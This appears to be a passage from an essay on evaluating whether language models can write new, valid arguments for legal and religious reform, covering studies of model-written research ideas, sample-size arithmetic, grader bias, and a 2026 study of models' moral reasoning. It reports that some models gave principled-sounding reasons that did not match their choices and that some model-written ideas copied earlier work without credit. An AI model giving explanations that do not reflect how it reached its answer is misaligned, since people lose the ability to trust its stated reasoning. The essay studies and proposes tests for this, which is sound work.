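Testing whether an argument is new requires graders who search for earlier versions. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that model-written research documents were copied and to search for the originals. The experts judged that 24% of the 50 documents copied existing work or borrowed heavily from it without credit, counting only cases that the earlier work's authors confirmed. These included two of the four example ideas that Si and colleagues had published. Because all 50 documents were model-written, the study can't show that models copy more than people do, but it does show that an expert who reads an idea without searching can mistake an old one for a new one.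 This mistake is probably more likely in Jewish law, where the earlier version may be in a Hebrew collection that few people own.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, in which 43 researchers each carried out one idea from the first study. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from the model. The researchers were assigned ideas at random within their preferred topics and spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results blind. The table gives the average scores out of ten for these 43 ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

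| Measure | Human ideas, before / after | Model's ideas, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 / 4.90 | 5.78 / 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 / 4.48 | 5.65 / 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 / 4.78 | 6.00 / 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 / 3.97 | 5.38 / 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the ranking flipped. Reviewers in the first study had often assumed that a proposed method would work. In the second study, reviewers could see whether the method worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high costs.

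The humans' final lead is less certain than the model's decline. The lead was statistically significant on most measures when Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, but not when they counted each of the 43 projects once. The second count is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent.

The closest thing to an experiment for testing a legal argument is a serious attempt to refute it. After the first round of grading, a scholar who opposes the conclusion could write an objection, and the author, human or model, could reply. New graders would then mark the whole exchange. GPT-5's argument about virtual places might have looked clever in the first round but lost marks in the second, after an opponent pointed out that one of the sources it cites measures places in cubits.

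### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose graders see two arguments for the same reform, one by a model and one by a scholar, and choose the better. If the two are equally good on average, graders should choose the model's about 50% of the time. Suppose the testers want an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 65%, and will accept a 5% risk of announcing a preference when there is none. They need about

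*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5)]² ≈ 85

comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

The 85 comparisons must be independent. If five graders each compare the same 17 pairs, they produce 85 judgments, but one unusually good argument can win five of them. The safest plan is to use 85 different unpublished questions, each with its own pair of arguments, though that is a lot of questions for one school of law.

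Noisy grading could push the number higher. The two law graduates in Suttle and Lillis's study agreed on 100 of 180 pairs of arguments. If both were equally good at spotting the better argument and made independent mistakes, the chance *q* that either picked it satisfies

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 100/180,

which gives *q* = 2/3. Graders like these would prefer the model's argument only 67% of the time even if it were better in every pair. If it were better in three-quarters of the pairs, they would prefer it about 58% of the time, and the test would need about 280 comparisons. Experienced scholars may do better than two graduates, but testers should measure this in a small trial first.

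A model doesn't have to beat scholars to be useful to a reformer. If graders agree that one of its arguments is new, valid and in need of an answer, that would show that a model can produce such an argument, provided the testers report how many attempts it took. The larger test compares models with scholars. An even split over 85 comparisons would not prove that they are equal, because a true preference rate anywhere from about 39% to 61% would still be plausible.

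### Checking the reasons a model gives

A model might reach its conclusion without using the tradition's interpretive method and then write a respectable argument to fit. That argument could still be valid, but the model's next answer might not follow the method at all.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in models' responses to moral dilemmas. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case of stolen food, using three kinds of prompt, and collected more than 600 responses. Language models then placed each response on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning. Reasoning at the lowest stage is based on fear of punishment, at the fourth on respect for rules and social order, and at the top two on abstract principles.

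The judges placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, where Kasat and colleagues put only about 20% of people. About half of people are at stage four, compared with 10% of the responses. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers without reasoning as they do.

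The high scores are weak evidence for that. A person with firm principles would also reason at the same stage about all six dilemmas, and two answers at the same stage can have quite different content. Developers also train models to talk about rights and harm, and that language scores at the top stages, as the researchers acknowledge. No human checked the judges' classifications.

The study's more relevant finding is that some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. Even this is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify a person's reasons, and people at different stages can make the same choice. Across all the models, reasons and choices matched fairly well. The study gives good reason to doubt a model's explanations, but it didn't test whether changing a reason would change the answer.

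A test of legal arguments could alter a source and check whether the model's conclusion changes. For example, the codes say that a priest may still give the priestly blessing after breaking a commandment that binds all Jews. A tester could reverse this rule throughout the model's library. The model should then no longer reach the permissive conclusion, but altering a passage about the blessing's melody should not affect the conclusion.

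A scholar would have to write down in advance what the method requires, because an argument with two independent supports should still hold without one of them. For example, the case for Tunisia's ban on polygamy still stands without Qur'an 4:129, since the ruler's power to restrict a permitted act remains. The altered texts should also be obscure, because a model will retain a famous verse from training even after a tester removes it. A model that points out that a passage has been changed should get credit.

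The other check is to give the model a weak objection and a strong one, in equally neutral words. A weak objection to the Tunisian argument is that 4:3 allows four wives, since the argument already explains that verse. A strong one is that 4:129 goes on to tell a man not to leave a wife in suspense. A model that reasons well would keep its argument after the first objection and revise or properly defend it after the second.

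Testers could score a model by the share of strong objections that change its position minus the share of weak ones that do. A model that always changes its position would score zero, as would one that never does. The models that reversed their positions on abortion and affirmative action were given only serious counterarguments, so nobody could calculate this score for them.

### Graders who oppose reform

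The hardest problem is that scholars may reject a good argument for reform because they oppose changing the ruling. In mathematics, if a proof is written in a formal language, a program can verify every step, so a mathematician can't reject the theorem just because they dislike it. Legal and religious traditions have no such program, and the people qualified to grade an argument for reform are often those most committed to the existing ruling.

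In December 2006 the law committee of Judaism's Conservative movement voted on two contradictory opinions about homosexuality. *Homosexuality Revisited* (Roth, 2006) defended the existing prohibition and the policy that the committee had adopted in 1992 by 19 votes to 3. *Homosexuality, Human Dignity & Halakhah* (Dorff, Nevins and Reisner, 2006) argued for change. It allowed gay rabbis and same-sex unions but kept some of the biblical prohibition, according to The Forward's *Conservative Panel Votes To Permit Gay Rabbis*. The committee approved both opinions with 13 votes each.

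The published votes show that members' approval of an opinion closely followed their agreement with it. Of the 25 members, only Adam Kligfeld voted for both opinions. The other 12 who supported Roth's opinion all voted against the permissive one. Of the 12 who supported only the permissive opinion, eight voted against Roth's and four abstained.

In a letter quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Conservative Rabbis Explain Themselves* (2006), Kligfeld explained that he took seriously the Talmudic idea of two conflicting opinions. He also wanted any change to have a majority behind it, so his double vote was partly tactical. Roth resigned from the committee. In *Why I quit the Conservative law committee*, he called the permissive position "outside the halachic framework", which is a judgment about its validity as well as its conclusion.

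One reply is to have graders judge whether an argument is valid separately from whether they agree with it. The committee voted on whether to approve each opinion, so a member could respect an argument and still vote against it. If members had been asked about validity separately, more of them might have called the opposing opinion valid. Roth himself wrote that a good posek may start with a preferred conclusion, as long as he can tell when that preference has blinded him to a bad argument.

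There is some evidence that trained people can keep their own values out of their interpretations. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 judges and 800 members of the public. The public's answers varied with their cultural values, but the judges' did not, even though the same values divided the judges on contested political issues. Those problems probably mattered less to the judges than a question about marriage or worship matters to a rabbi.

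Bao and colleagues similarly found that, among the 6,749 scientists who rated model-written ideas, senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas but did not rate their quality lower. However, scientists thought an idea more likely to be true when it resembled their own, so asking about quality and adoption separately removes only part of the bias.

Pairing arguments for the same reform also helps. A grader who dislikes the reform has the same reason to dislike both arguments, and can still say which is better argued unless he dismisses both without reading them closely. Testers could also let an argument pass with less than a majority. Religion News Service (2006) reported that the Conservative committee's rules required only six votes to accept an opinion, so a hostile majority could not always block it.

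Drawing graders from several schools is another partial remedy, because a reform in one school may be settled law in another. Sunni jurists would treat an argument against 'awl, the proportional reduction of inheritance shares, as an attack on a settled rule, but Twelver jurists already reject the practice. A Twelver grader has no reason to resist the conclusion but may be too lenient on the argument. Sunni jurists would still have to judge whether the argument starts from premises they accept.

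Testers could also use past reforms that scholars first resisted and later accepted, since the tradition's eventual judgment is known. But a model may have seen the arguments in training, because those for the prosbul, the obligatory bequest and lending at interest are all in print. Models trained only on old text could avoid this problem, but they are still too weak for this work. Acceptance also doesn't prove that the original argument was good, since it may reflect public pressure. Roth insisted that the law, the science and the morality had not changed between 1992 and 2006, only the amount of public agitation.

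Little-known reforms would suit the test better, such as a change made by one local court whose records nobody has digitised. Testers could ask a model to argue for the change without telling it what happened. They could also give the graders the court's reasoning, with names and dates removed. If the graders reject that as firmly as they reject the model's argument, their marks may reflect their attitude to reform more than the model's ability.
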